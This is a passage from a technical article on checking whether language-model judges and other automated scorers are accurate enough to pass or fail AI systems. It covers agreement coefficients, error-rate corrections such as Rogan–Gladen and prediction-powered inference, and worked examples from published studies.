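*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025) uses two of these conventions to test whether a language model qualifies as a judge. The Nvidia researchers had 54 models judge 1,994 answers to questions about documents. Three trained annotators had already scored each answer as wrong, partly right or right.

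Han and colleagues first require a judge to have a correlation of at least 0.80 with the annotators' average, because a published guide to correlation coefficients calls values from 0.80 upwards "very strong". Of the 54 judges, 36 passed. Han and colleagues recognise that a judge can pass this stage while being consistently too harsh, so they added a second one. They calculate the judge's average kappa with the individual annotators and compare it with the annotators' average kappa with each other, which is 0.801. A judge within one standard deviation of the human mean counts as "human-like", and a judge more than one standard deviation above it counts as "super-consistent". The top tier contains 23 human-like judges and 4 super-consistent ones.

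Adding a test of agreement was an improvement, but the second stage has weaknesses. Three annotators form only three pairs, so the standard deviation is calculated from three numbers. One erratic annotator increases the standard deviation, which can let a worse judge fall within it. The result also depends on the chosen width, since half a standard deviation would admit 18 judges to the top tier and 1.96 standard deviations would admit 33.

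The published scores also don't match the stated human mean of 0.801. A judge with a kappa of 0.792 is listed as 0.41 standard deviations above the mean, when it should be below it. The scores seem to centre on about 0.78, and they imply a standard deviation of about 0.025. If they centred on 0.801 with the same standard deviation, roughly half of the 27 top-tier judges would drop out of that tier.

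The annotators' alpha was 0.79. If that is the reliability of one annotator, a judge as noisy as one annotator should have a correlation of 0.85 with the average of three. The "very strong" minimum of 0.80 is therefore somewhat easier to reach than the level of a single annotator. Only 13 of the 54 judges reach 0.85.

Caban proposes minimums that rise with the consequences of a mistake:

| Use of the scores | Minimum alpha |
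|---|---|
| Exploring what a system can do | 0.67 |
| Scoring safety, bias, fairness or risk | 0.70 |
| Deciding on deployment, compliance or regulatory reporting | 0.80 |

The lowest tier, 0.67, is Krippendorff's limit for tentative conclusions, and the highest, 0.80, equals his limit for reliable ones. It is sensible to link the minimum to the stakes, but the step from 0.67 to 0.70 is too small to mean much in practice. By Fisher's formula for correlations, a scorer with an observed value of 0.70 needs about 1,200 outputs before its 95% interval excludes 0.67. The top tier is hard to reach. The annotators in *Judge's Verdict* passed a supervised trial of 350 tasks and had weekly evaluation sessions, but their alpha of 0.79 would fall just short of it.

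Most published evaluations don't report the figures needed to apply these tiers. Caban surveyed 55 papers on the evaluation of AI agents and related topics, and reports that 26 contain no chance-corrected agreement statistic. The total in his own breakdown is 31, because another five papers give only raw agreement. Neither figure is an estimate for the whole field, since Caban picked the papers to illustrate different kinds of failure, and five of the 55 have no ratings of their own to check.

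Caban also classed 44 of the papers, or 80%, as using a missing, unsuitable or incompletely reported statistic. To test his coding, he had three language models code the same papers. The four coders had an alpha of 0.834 on which statistic a paper reported, but only 0.549 on whether its use was correct. The second figure is below the lowest of Caban's own tiers, so he reports the 80% together with the range across coders, which was 61% to 84%.

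### Matching the experts instead

Many evaluators prefer a different rule, under which a scorer is good enough if it agrees with experts as well as the experts agree with each other. The comparison of the banking verifier with two bankers was one example. The rule adapts to the difficulty of the task, so it doesn't require a scorer to predict ratings that no expert could predict. It also has an explicit purpose that people can discuss, which is to replace one expert with a program.

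When experts agree closely, their agreement can show how far automated scorers fall short. Caban cites a study in which two people judging the same outputs had a kappa of 0.835 with each other. A program that searched the outputs for expected strings of text had a kappa of 0.049 with each of them, close to chance. A single language-model judge reached 0.567, higher than the 0.432 reached by a panel of three models. None of these scorers agreed with the two people closely enough to replace either one.

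When the experts agree poorly, the rule becomes too easy to pass, because a scorer can beat their agreement with each other and still be noisier than an expert. Evaluators also have some control over the standard. Untrained raters, a vague rubric or a hurried schedule will all lower human agreement, and with it the level the scorer has to match.

It also matters what the experts were rating. In 2012 an unpublished but widely reported study by Shermis and Hamner claimed that programs marked school essays as accurately as human readers did. Perelman (2024), in *Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner*, objects that the study never defined the writing ability it was supposed to measure, and that half of the samples were single paragraphs rather than essays. A program may well match people on a short paragraph, where there is little to judge, but that would be weak evidence that it could match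 them on a long argument.

A fairer comparison leaves out each expert in turn and checks whether the scorer or the omitted expert agrees better with the remaining experts. This way, neither side gains an advantage from having helped to set the reference score. The Alternative Annotator Test, published in 2025, works this way.

This comparison, too, can mislead when failures are rare if it uses raw agreement. If 5% of a chatbot's answers are unsafe, a program that never flags anything scores only five percentage points below a perfect doctor. An evaluator who tolerates a ten-point shortfall because the program is much cheaper would accept it. The evaluator can prevent this by comparing the program and the doctor separately on unsafe and acceptable answers.

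### What a fixed 0.70 demands

A fixed minimum has practical advantages despite its weak origins. It takes almost no work to apply once the calibration set exists, and anyone can check it, including a buyer or regulator who doesn't trust the developer. In Texas, the company that built the engine also evaluated it, but it had less room to decide afterwards what counted as good because someone else had published the limits years earlier. A fixed minimum also catches gross failures. Any of the usual values would have rejected the program that searched for strings and the two small judges described earlier, which had correlations of 0.28 and 0.34.

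A fixed minimum is harder to manipulate than a relative standard, but a developer can still choose the most flattering coefficient or a calibration set with an unusually wide spread of scores. The minimum constrains the developer only if they have also committed in advance to a formula and to a random sample of the outputs under test.

The main objection is that the same minimum is much stricter on some data than on others. The table applies 0.70 to four sets of ratings from earlier sections, using the ceiling formulas. The last two columns compare the share of variance in true scores that a single expert predicts with the share that a scorer predicts at a correlation of exactly 0.70.

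| Reference score | Perfect scorer's correlation | One expert's correlation | Predicted by one expert | Predicted by a scorer at 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three psychiatrists, on whether the AI makes its limits clear | 0.47 | 0.14 | 9% | Impossible |
| Three psychiatrists, on the factor where they agreed most | 0.75 | 0.41 | 30% | 88% |
| Two raters of essays by English learners | 0.82 | 0.58 | 50% | 73% |
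| Three chemical and biological safety experts, on harm | 0.97 | 0.90 | 85% | 52% |

For the psychiatrists' ratings in the first row, a minimum of 0.70 would reject every possible scorer. In the second row, it would accept only scorers far more accurate than a psychiatrist and reject many useful ones. It is most lax for the safety experts' ratings, where a wrong mark probably does the most harm. There it would accept a scorer that leaves 48% of the variance in true scores unexplained, whereas one expert leaves 15%.

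An evaluator can set a rule in advance without using the same minimum value for every data set. The rule could require a scorer to correlate with the panel's average at least as well as one more expert would. The minimum would then be 0.90 for the safety experts, 0.58 for the essay raters, and at most 0.41 for the psychiatrists. The psychiatrists' value is low because a single psychiatrist's ratings predict the panel's average poorly.

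The rule should therefore also set a minimum for the reference score, which is what Krippendorff designed his limits for. If the ceiling is below 0.70, the evaluator needs better ratings before testing any scorer. Raising the ceiling to 0.70 for the factor in the first row would take eleven psychiatrists per answer instead of three, according to the Spearman–Brown formula. Defining the factor more clearly would probably cost less, since two of the three psychiatrists seem to have applied different criteria.

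## How often does a scorer with a given coefficient pass the wrong system?

A scorer that meets its acceptance minimum still marks some outputs wrongly. Under certain assumptions, the coefficient determines how many, but not whether most of these mistakes are missed failures or false alarms. The verdict on the system depends on which kind is more common.

### Single outputs

Suppose that automated scores and reference scores are jointly normal with correlation r, and that both the scorer and the experts fail the lower half of the outputs. They then reach the same verdict on this share of outputs:

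agreement = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

The formula follows from a theorem that Sheppard published in 1898. After standardising both sets of scores, an evaluator can write the automated score as r times the reference score plus independent noise. If the evaluator plots each output with its reference score on one axis and its standardised noise on the other, the points form a round cloud. The experts' cut and the scorer's cut are straight lines through the centre of the cloud, separated by an angle whose cosine is r. The experts and the scorer disagree on the outputs in the two wedges between these lines. For r = 0.70 the angle is 45.6 degrees, so the two wedges cover 91 of the 360 degrees and contain 25% of the outputs.

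With a cut at the median, agreement is 75% at a correlation of 0.70, 80% at 0.80 and 86% at 0.90, compared with 50% for a coin toss. To agree on 95% of outputs, the scorer would need a correlation of 0.988. Agreement is hard to achieve with this cut because many outputs lie close to it, where a small difference in score changes the verdict.

Few tests put the cut at the median, and other cuts have no such simple formula, but personnel psychologists have worked out the answers. In *The Relationship of Validity Coefficients to the Practical Effectiveness of Tests*, Taylor and Russell (1939) defended hiring tests against what they considered unwarranted pessimism. Such tests typically had correlations of 0.20 to 0.50 with later job performance, and by a popular index of the time, a correlation of 0.50 was only 13% as good as a perfect one. Taylor and Russell thought employers should instead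 ask what share of the people they hire with the test will turn out satisfactory.

The answer depends on three numbers: the test's correlation with performance, the share of applicants who would be satisfactory, and the selection ratio, which is the share of applicants the employer hires. Suppose half of all applicants would be satisfactory and the test has a correlation of 0.50. If the employer hires the 30% with the best scores, 74% of them will be satisfactory. If it hires only the top 10%, 84% will be. This test can even give slightly better results than a perfect one if the employer using it is more selective. With a selection ratio of 20%, 78% of those hired are satisfactory, compared with 77% for a perfect test with a selection ratio of 65%.

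The same tables apply to a scorer that picks out the worst outputs instead of the best applicants. The last column below covers the case where 10% of outputs are real failures and the scorer flags the lowest-scoring 10%.

| Correlation | Same verdict, both cuts at the median | Flagged outputs that are real failures, 10% flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 67% | 32% |
| 0.70 | 75% | 47% |
| 0.80 | 80% | 56% |
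| 0.90 | 86% | 69% |

A correlation of 0.70 should serve a developer well if doctors will review the most suspicious answers. Almost half of the answers the doctors read will be real failures, compared with a tenth if they read answers at random. But the scorer flags exactly as many answers as there are failures, so the same column also gives the share of failures it catches, and at 0.70 it misses 53% of them.

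### From choosing systems to passing them

Taylor and Russell's method also works for whole AI systems, provided that r is the correlation between systems' average scores and not between single outputs. Suppose a buyer has a long list of chatbots, half of which truly meet the required standard, and passes the better-scoring half using a scorer with a correlation of 0.90 across systems. According to the tables, 86% of the chatbots that pass meet the standard, and the other 14% are false passes.

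This calculation assumes that the buyer passes exactly half of the chatbots, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change which ones pass. With a fixed pass mark, the number that pass depends on how lenient the scorer is. If its scores are about half a standard deviation too high, 70% of the chatbots pass. The correlation is still 0.90, but only 70% of the passes are correct, and 42% of the chatbots that should have failed get through instead of 14%.

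A developer testing a single chatbot has no list of competitors from which to work out how common good systems are, so the useful quantities are the scorer's error rates on that chatbot's outputs.

### Two scorers with the same phi

For pass-fail labels, the coefficient can be calculated from the true positive rate (TPR), the false positive rate (FPR) and the true failure share p. Guesné, Hanser and colleagues (2024), in *Mind your prevalence!*, derive the formula for models that predict the toxicity and other properties of chemicals. It takes a shorter form with q as the share of outputs that the scorer flags:

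q = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)

phi = (TPR − FPR) × √[p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q))]

Three numbers go into phi and one comes out, so very different scorers can have the same phi. Take a system whose true failure rate is 10%, and a pass mark that allows at most 8%. The system should fail. Here is how two scorers would mark 1,000 of its outputs, of which 100 are real failures:

| | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|
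| True positive rate | 50% | 95% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 11.7% |
| Real failures flagged, out of 100 | 50 | 95 |
| Acceptable outputs flagged, out of 900 | 9 | 105 |
| Reported failure rate | 5.9% | 20% |
| Phi | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Kappa | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Verdict | Pass | Fail |

Scorer A wrongly passes this system. It would pass any system with a true failure rate of up to 14%, because it misses half of the failures and adds too few false alarms to offset them. Scorer B correctly fails this system, but it would fail every system, even a faultless one, because it flags 11.7% of acceptable outputs and the limit is 8%.

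No minimum phi would accept one scorer and reject the other. Their kappas are almost the same, and raw agreement is higher for A (94%) than for B (89%), even though A is the scorer that passes the bad system.

A higher phi does limit how far the reported rate can stray. The lowest possible rate for a given phi comes from a scorer that never flags an acceptable output, and the highest from one that catches every failure. For a true rate of 10%, the limits are:

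| Phi | Lowest rate the scorer could report | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 3.8% | 23.6% |
| 0.70 | 5.2% | 18.5% |
| 0.80 | 6.6% | 14.8% |
| 0.90 | 8.3% | 12.1% |

So a phi above about 0.885 would rule out a false pass for this system, apart from sampling error. This gives only limited support for relying on a minimum coefficient. If the system's true failure rate were 9%, closer to the pass mark, the scorer would need a phi of 0.94. Noisy labels can also make such values unattainable. At the original failure rate, a flawless scorer would have a phi of only 0.78 when compared with a doctor who mislabels 5% of the unsafe answers and 5% of the acceptable ones.

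### Why a bigger test doesn't help

Over thousands of outputs, a scorer's random errors largely cancel, but, as noted earlier, its strictness or leniency doesn't. Feng and colleagues use this formula for the rate that the scorer reports on average:

reported rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × true rate

The number of outputs doesn't appear in it. With more outputs, the result settles ever more closely on the reported rate, which is 5.9% for scorer A and a true rate of 10%. The chance that the system passes with at most 8% flagged is therefore:

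| Outputs tested | With a perfect scorer | With scorer A |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 32% | 86% |
| 1,000 | 2% | More than 99% |
| 10,000 | Practically 0% | Practically 100% |

A larger test protects against a false pass if the scorer is perfect, but with scorer A it makes one nearly certain. With scorer B, a larger test makes a false fail nearly certain, because a faultless system has a 16% chance of passing a test of 100 outputs and practically no chance of passing a test of 1,000. A larger test also narrows the confidence interval, which will make the wrong result look more trustworthy if the interval accounts only for sampling error.

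The same scorer can overrate weak systems and underrate strong ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a judge that accepts 30% of incorrect answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. It reports an accuracy of 60% for a system that is right 50% of the time, and 84% for one that is right 90% of the time. Its score is accurate only for a system that is right 75% of the time. A developer who measured the judge's bias on last year's chatbot therefore can't correct this year's result by subtracting the same amount.

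Evaluators often try to correct a judge by combining its verdicts from several prompts or runs, which *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists among the usual rough remedies. This may not remove a bias that the judge repeats in every run, as happened in the counselling study.

Adding different judges helps more, but less than their number implies. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that the errors of ten language-model judges had an average pairwise correlation of 0.21. They calculate that the ten provide about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. The standard formula for this is:

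effective number = k / [1 + (k − 1) × average correlation]

With an average correlation of 0.21, ten judges are worth 10/2.89, or about 3.5, independent judges. If the correlation stayed at 0.21, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones. Hossain and colleagues found stronger dependence among the more accurate frontier judges, including judges from different providers. In up to 28% of their comparisons between systems, an evaluator would have declared one system significantly better only by ignoring the judges' shared errors.

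Better judges are less biased, but they still need checking. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), the smallest of eight judges changed 32% of its verdicts when the researchers reversed the order of the two answers, while the most capable group changed 12% to 15%. Eight judges on one dataset are too few to show how far this trend will go, and answer order matters less in a test that marks answers one at a time.

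### Bias in real scorers

The two invented scorers have real counterparts. In *UDHRBench*, Raad, Morssy and colleagues (2026) put 1,124 human rights questions to four chatbots. Two of the researchers labelled whether each answer was in line with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and four language models then judged the same answers. Excluding borderline answers and refusals left 3,356 answers, 32.7% of which the researchers had labelled as conflicting with the Declaration. The figures below compare three of the judges, given the shortest prompt, with the human labels. The flagged shares and phi come from the published counts.

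| Judge | Phi | Share flagged | Difference from the human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 0.72 | 28.6% | −4.1 points |
| Gemini | 0.72 | 33.8% | +1.0 point |
| ChatGPT | 0.75 | 37.3% | +4.6 points |

Grok and Gemini have nearly the same phi, but with a pass mark of 30%, this set of answers would pass with Grok as the judge and fail with Gemini. ChatGPT has the highest phi but also the largest error in the share. When Raad and colleagues added more detailed instructions and four worked examples to the prompt, Gemini's phi rose to 0.76, but its reported share went from 1.0 point too high to 1.8 points too low. A developer tuning the prompt to raise phi would have counted this change as an improvement, even though the error in the share grew.

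These differences would probably be wider on a full set of answers, because the comparison leaves out the 711 borderline answers on which judges differ most. With the more detailed prompt but no examples, ChatGPT called 62% of them violations and Grok 47%. The fourth judge, the Qatari model Fanar, called only 9% violations. The 32.7% figure is not a reliable estimate of the rate in everyday use, because the questions were designed to provoke violations and the same two researchers wrote them and labelled the answers.

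In other tests, nearly all the errors are in the same direction. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark for legal questions, reports that its judge agreed with human raters on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers, and the counts give a phi of 0.76. In 10.8% of cases the judge rejected an answer that the raters accepted, and in only 0.9% it accepted one that they rejected. As a result, the judge put GPT-4o's accuracy at 62.1%, while the raters put it at 72.0%. If a law firm required 70%, GPT-4o would be a false fail. The researchers attribute the difference to the judge's strictness about answers that were factually consistent but left something unstated, which makes the error systematic.

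Some scorers in everyday use miss far more. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) compares an automated quality check with a full human review of transcripts from an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In one batch, the reviewers found nine recurring problems, such as carts containing items the customer never ordered, and the check had caught two of them. In a batch of 100 conversations, they confirmed 23 defects, and the check had caught none. Pooling the batches, the researchers estimate that the check catches about 18% of recurring problems. If a scorer caught one failure in five and raised no false alarms, a system that fails 10% of the time would appear to fail 2% of the time, and an 8% pass mark would let through any system that fails up to 40% of the time.

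Some of this was due to how the developers set up the evaluation, not to the judge. In a set of 220 conversations, the language-model judge noted a suspected bug in 125, but none of those failed the check. The judge could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it filed 113 of 114 notes about the cart or the order confirmation under brand voice. The developers had connected the pass-fail check only to crashes and a few fixed rules, so the judge's scores did not affect it, and using a better language model as the judge would not have changed which conversations passed.

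The estimate of one in five is also rough. With only nine problems, the 95% interval for the first batch runs from 6% to 55%. The figure counts kinds of problem instead of individual faulty conversations, so it isn't strictly a true positive rate, and the test conversations included many of the long, complicated orders that the check handles worst. Human reviewers also miss defects. When two people independently read 80 conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9. Nor do Zhang and colleagues show a good coefficient hiding a bad scorer. A scorer that caught a fifth of failures and raised no false alarms would have a phi of 0.43 when 10% of outputs fail, so an acceptance minimum of 0.70 would reject it.

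A scorer can also be biased on one measure and nearly unbiased on another. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) compared a language-model judge with one human rater on 200 responses to a safety benchmark. Each response was scored 0, 0.5 or 1, where 1 meant safe. The judge's mean was 0.693 and the human's was 0.545, so a system that needed a mean of 0.6 would pass with the judge and fail with the human. Most of the gap comes from the 77 responses that the judge scored 0.5 for not refusing firmly enough. The human scored 57 of them 0.

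When the researchers reduced the scores to two labels, with 0 and 0.5 counting as failures, the gap almost disappeared. The human counted 96 failures (48%) and the judge 90 (45%), because the judge's 23 missed failures and 17 false alarms mostly cancelled out. Its phi was only 0.60, lower than that of any judge in the human-rights table above. An acceptance minimum of 0.70 would have rejected it, even though its failure share was closer to the human one than Grok's or ChatGPT's.

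That cancellation is luck, because it depends on how common failures are. The judge caught 76% of failures and wrongly flagged 16% of acceptable responses, so at a true failure rate of 5% it would flag about 19% of responses.

Even these error rates may not apply beyond the 200 validation responses. In the main experiment, the judge flagged 7.5% of the responses from Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.63% of those from Gemma 3n. It can't have wrongly flagged 16% of the acceptable responses there, since it flagged far fewer than 16% of all responses. A random sample of 100 responses from each model would have contained about 8 flagged responses, but the validation set contained 90, so it must have been quite unlike the full run. If the unflagged responses in the full run contained real failures as often as those in the validation set (23 in 110), Qwen's true failure rate would be about 25%. Checking a random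 sample of the unflagged responses by hand would show whether the rate is that high.

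## How can the pass mark be corrected for the scorer's errors?

An evaluator who knows a scorer's true and false positive rates can estimate the true failure rate from the scorer's marks. The evaluator can then compare this estimate with the pass mark, or keep the reported rate and adjust the pass mark instead. In practice, the true and false positive rates are themselves estimates from a calibration set, so the pass-fail decision also needs a margin for their uncertainty.

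### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Epidemiologists met this problem long before AI evaluators did. A screening test misses some sick people and flags some healthy ones, so the share who test positive is not the share who are ill. In 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction that simply rearranges the formula for the reported rate:

true rate = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Scorers A and B from the previous section had the same phi but reported failure rates of 5.9% and 20% for the same system. The correction gives (5.9 − 1)/(50 − 1) = 10% for A and (20 − 11.7)/(95 − 11.7) = 10% for B, the true rate in both cases. For the health chatbot, the judge caught 18 of the 32 answers that the doctors called unsafe and raised no false alarms, so its true positive rate is 56% and the correction raises the reported failure rate from 4.5% to 8.0%.

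Dividing by TPR − FPR also magnifies errors. If that difference is 0.2, an error of one percentage point in the reported rate becomes five points in the corrected rate. The corrected failure rate can even be negative, for example if the estimated false positive rate is 5% and the scorer flags 4% of outputs.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* therefore pairs the correction with a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty in both error rates. The formula adds a few imaginary right and wrong marks to each count, so that a scorer with no observed false alarms doesn't get a false positive rate of exactly zero. With the doctors' 400 answers as the calibration set and the judge's marks on the other 3,600, the chatbot's 95% interval runs from 5.4% to 10.9%, which is entirely above the 5% limit.

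However, the doctors' 400 marks alone give an interval of 5.3% to 10.7%, so the judge's 3,600 extra marks have added nothing.

### Moving the pass mark

Feng and colleagues build the same relationship into a statistical test, which has four steps.

1. **Null hypothesis.** The evaluator presumes that the system fails too often, meaning that its true failure rate is at or above the pass mark α. The system passes only if the data are strong enough to reject this.
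2. **Translated pass mark.** The evaluator works out what the scorer would report, on average, for a system exactly at the pass mark: α′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α
3. **Margin.** The evaluator subtracts a margin from α′ to get the critical value. For a 5% risk of a false pass, the margin is 1.645 × √[α′(1 − α′)/n + α² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ + (1 − α)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀]
4. **Decision.** The system passes if the scorer flags a smaller share of its outputs than the critical value.

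Here n is the number of machine-scored outputs, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of failures and acceptable outputs in the calibration set. The three terms under the root are the sampling error in the scorer's reported rate, the uncertainty in its true positive rate and the uncertainty in its false positive rate.

For the health chatbot, the 5% limit on the doctors' scale becomes 0.5625 × 5% = 2.8% on the judge's scale. The judge flagged 4.5%, so the chatbot fails even before the evaluator subtracts a margin. The developer mistakenly compared the judge's 4.5% with the doctors' 5% limit.

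### A worked case

Suppose the pass mark is 10% and a scorer with a true positive rate of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.05 has marked 5,000 outputs. Both rates come from 500 expert-labelled outputs, of which 50 are failures. The evaluator accepts a 5% risk of a false pass.

The translated pass mark is 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.10 = 13.5%. The three terms under the root are 0.000023, 0.000018 and 0.000086, which sum to 0.000127, so the margin is 1.645 × √0.000127, or about 1.9 points. Subtracting the margin from the translated pass mark gives a critical value of about 11.6%. The system passes if the scorer flags at most 582 of the 5,000 outputs.

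A scorer with these error rates flags 11.6% of outputs, on average, when the true failure rate is (11.6 − 5)/85 = 7.8%. So a system needs a true failure rate of about 7.8% to have a 50% chance of passing a test whose stated limit is 10%. Two thirds of the variance behind the margin comes from uncertainty about the false positive rate. Scoring 50,000 outputs instead of 5,000 would raise the 7.8% only to 8.0%, whereas doubling the expert labels to 1,000 would raise it to 8.3%.

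The evaluator could also ignore the scorer and test the system on the 500 expert labels alone. That test has a critical value of 10% − 1.645 × √(0.1 × 0.9/500), which is also 7.8%. The table compares the chance of passing under both tests, and adds a third in which the evaluator somehow knows the scorer's error rates exactly:

| True failure rate | Scorer with 500 labels | 500 labels alone | Scorer with known error rates |
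|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 9% | 19% | 17% | 55% |
| 8% | 45% | 43% | 98% |
| 7% | 74% | 76% | More than 99% |
| 6% | 92% | 95% | More than 99% |

This scorer is reasonably good, with a phi of 0.75 when 10% of outputs fail, but 5,000 of its marks hardly change the outcome.

### When the scorer is worth using

Feng and colleagues derive the condition under which their test passes more good systems than expert labels alone do. With p as the system's true failure rate, and with large samples of both kinds, it is:

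(TPR − FPR)² > [α² × TPR(1 − TPR)/p + (1 − α)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/(1 − p)] / [p(1 − p)]

In the worked case, the left side of the condition is 0.72. The right side is 0.64 when the true failure rate is 9% and 0.83 when it is 7%, so the scorer helps systems close to the limit and slightly hurts clearly better ones. The condition is harder to meet for good systems because the share of failures in a set of expert labels varies less between samples when failures are rare, while the uncertainty in the translated pass mark stays the same.

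The researchers tested this on three public datasets with human labels. For Jigsaw (online comments) and Hate Speech (tweets), the systems under test were small language models that classified the texts, and a failure was a wrong classification. For SafeRLHF, the system was the chatbot Alpaca-7B, and a failure was an unsafe answer. Other language models acted as judges. For each setting, they drew new samples 1,000 times and counted the wrong verdicts.

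False passes stayed at the intended 5% on all three datasets. With an accurate judge, the test failed far fewer good systems than expert labels alone did, but with a poor judge it lost this advantage. The results are plotted as curves without a table, so they show the pattern more clearly than the size of the gain. In a simulation with 100 expert labels and a judge with a true positive rate of 0.95 and a false positive rate of 0.50, the test did no better than expert labels alone, and sometimes worse.

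The gap between the practical test and one with known error rates was also wide on every dataset. In the worked case, a system would have an even chance of passing at a true failure rate of 9.1% if the evaluator knew the error rates, but at 7.8% if the evaluator estimated them from 500 labels. Feng and colleagues tried to narrow the gap by restricting the estimates to a range the evaluator already believes contains the true values, such as a true positive rate within 5% of a known value. This helped most with fewer than 50 labels. It is risky because the evaluator must already know the scorer's error rates fairly well, and a wrong range can raise the rate of false passes.

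The risk of a false pass can exceed the promised 5% when the calibration set is small or failures are very rare. According to the abstract, the method controls false passes in finite samples, but the theorem caps the risk at 5% plus terms that shrink as the samples grow.

### Prediction-powered inference

Both methods so far use the expert labels only to estimate the scorer's error rates, and ignore how often the system failed in the labelled sample. If the 500 outputs in the worked case were a random sample, the 50 failures would be a failure rate of 10%, exactly at the limit, which would be evidence against passing the system.

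Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2023, uses this evidence. It takes the scorer's failure rate on the large set and adds the average gap between experts and scorer on the calibration set:

PPI estimate = scorer's rate on the large set + (experts' rate − scorer's rate on the calibration set)

For the chatbot, this is 4.5% + (8.0% − 4.5%) = 8.0%. The evaluator doesn't need separate true and false positive rates, and the same formula works for average scores on a scale.

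PPI++ is a refinement that decides how much weight to give the scorer:

PPI++ estimate = experts' rate + λ × (scorer's rate on the large set − scorer's rate on the calibration set)

With λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 the estimate doesn't use the scorer. The term in brackets indicates whether the calibration set happened to contain unusually many or few failures. If the judge had flagged 5% of the other 3,600 answers but only 4.5% of the 400 the doctors rated, those 400 probably contained slightly too few failures, and the estimate should rise. The evaluator chooses the λ that makes the estimate most precise. For the chatbot it is 0.87, so the estimate would rise from 8.0% to 8.4%.

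The evaluator passes the system only if the estimate is at least 1.645 standard errors below the pass mark. In the worked case, suppose the scorer flags 11.6% of the 5,000 outputs and 13.5% of a random calibration set of 500 outputs, 50 of which are failures. The system is then right at the threshold for passing Feng and colleagues' test. PPI++ estimates the failure rate at about 8.9%, which is not far enough below the 10% pass mark for the system to pass.

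### Bias, interval width and label cost

For the chatbot, all three corrections give the same estimate of 8.0%, but not the same precision:

| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Doctors' 400 marks alone | 5.3% to 10.7% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 5.4% to 10.9% |
| PPI | 6.1% to 9.9% |
| PPI++ | 6.1% to 9.9% |

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this order holds generally. With large samples and an imperfect scorer, PPI is always more precise than Rogan–Gladen. PPI++ with the best λ is at least as precise as PPI, and for pass-fail labels no other well-behaved method is more precise than PPI++.

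The simulations used 2,000 outputs, of which 20, 100 or 200 had human labels, and judges that were right 60% to 80% of the time on each kind of output. The uncorrected rate was badly biased in many settings. The corrections removed nearly all of the bias, although Rogan–Gladen left noticeable bias when there were only 20 labels. Intervals from PPI++ were typically 35% to 55% narrower than those from PPI. With the weakest judges, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

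Chen and colleagues then used votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two AI models. They took three pairs of models with 414 to 494 votes each, treated a random tenth of the votes as the calibration set, and had two language models judge the rest. They repeated the split 1,000 times. In three of the six combinations of judge and model pair, the interval from uncorrected marks never contained the true win rate. The 90% intervals from PPI++ contained it about as often as they should and were 0.27 to 0.30 wide, compared with 0.35 to 0.44 for PPI and 0.76 to 0.96 for Rogan–Gladen.

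That result puts PPI++ clearly ahead of the other corrections, but not ahead of using human labels alone. A tenth of the votes is 41 to 49 labels, which by the ordinary formula would give an interval 0.24 to 0.26 wide without any judge. The judges were weak, with a TPR − FPR of 0.14 to 0.46, so their scores added little information, and estimating λ from so few labels probably did more harm than good. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* similarly found that, on Chatbot Arena, none of the seven judges it tested was accurate enough for the Rogan–Gladen correction to beat human labels alone. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, even the small model GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

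The same paper gives the best argument for Rogan–Gladen: it works even when the calibration set has the wrong share of failures. Suppose an evaluator adds known failures until they make up half of the set. The scorer in the worked case would flag 47.5% of that set, which is 2.5 points too low, so PPI would add 2.5 points to the failure rate the scorer reports for the system. If the system's true failure rate is 10%, the scorer reports 13.5% and PPI raises that to 16%. Rogan–Gladen still gives 10%, because it uses the scorer's separate error rates on failures and acceptable outputs, which don't depend on the mix of the two in the set.

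This advantage requires the added failures to be as hard to spot as the system's own. If they are too obvious, the estimated true positive rate will be too high and the corrected failure rate too low. To get extra failures without this risk, an evaluator can randomly select outputs for labelling with known but unequal probabilities, for example by giving flagged outputs a higher chance. Chen and colleagues sketch an extension of their method that corrects the distortion from unequal selection by weighting each labelled output by the inverse of its chance of selection.

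The other argument for Rogan–Gladen is that it can require fewer labels. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, points out that an evaluator could in principle measure the scorer's error rates once and apply them to many systems, provided that the scorer makes the same errors on all of them. PPI++ needs a new set of labels for every system, so comparing two systems doubles the labelling.

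Fiedler also compares the methods when the scorer is poor. He had two language models answer questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known correct answers, and two others judge the answers. On biology questions, the judges could barely tell Gemma 3 12B's right answers from its wrong ones, with a TPR − FPR of 0.09 and 0.18. The Rogan–Gladen intervals for Gemma's accuracy covered most of the range from 0 to 1. PPI++ did much better, because λ shrinks toward zero as the scorer gets worse, so the estimate stays close to the one from the labels alone.

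Even so, PPI++ estimated that Gemma was 13 to 15 percentage points more accurate than the other model, when the real difference was 4.8 points, and most of its intervals excluded the real value. The labelled questions may have been an unrepresentative sample, and no method that relies on them can correct for that.

| | Rogan–Gladen | PPI | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|
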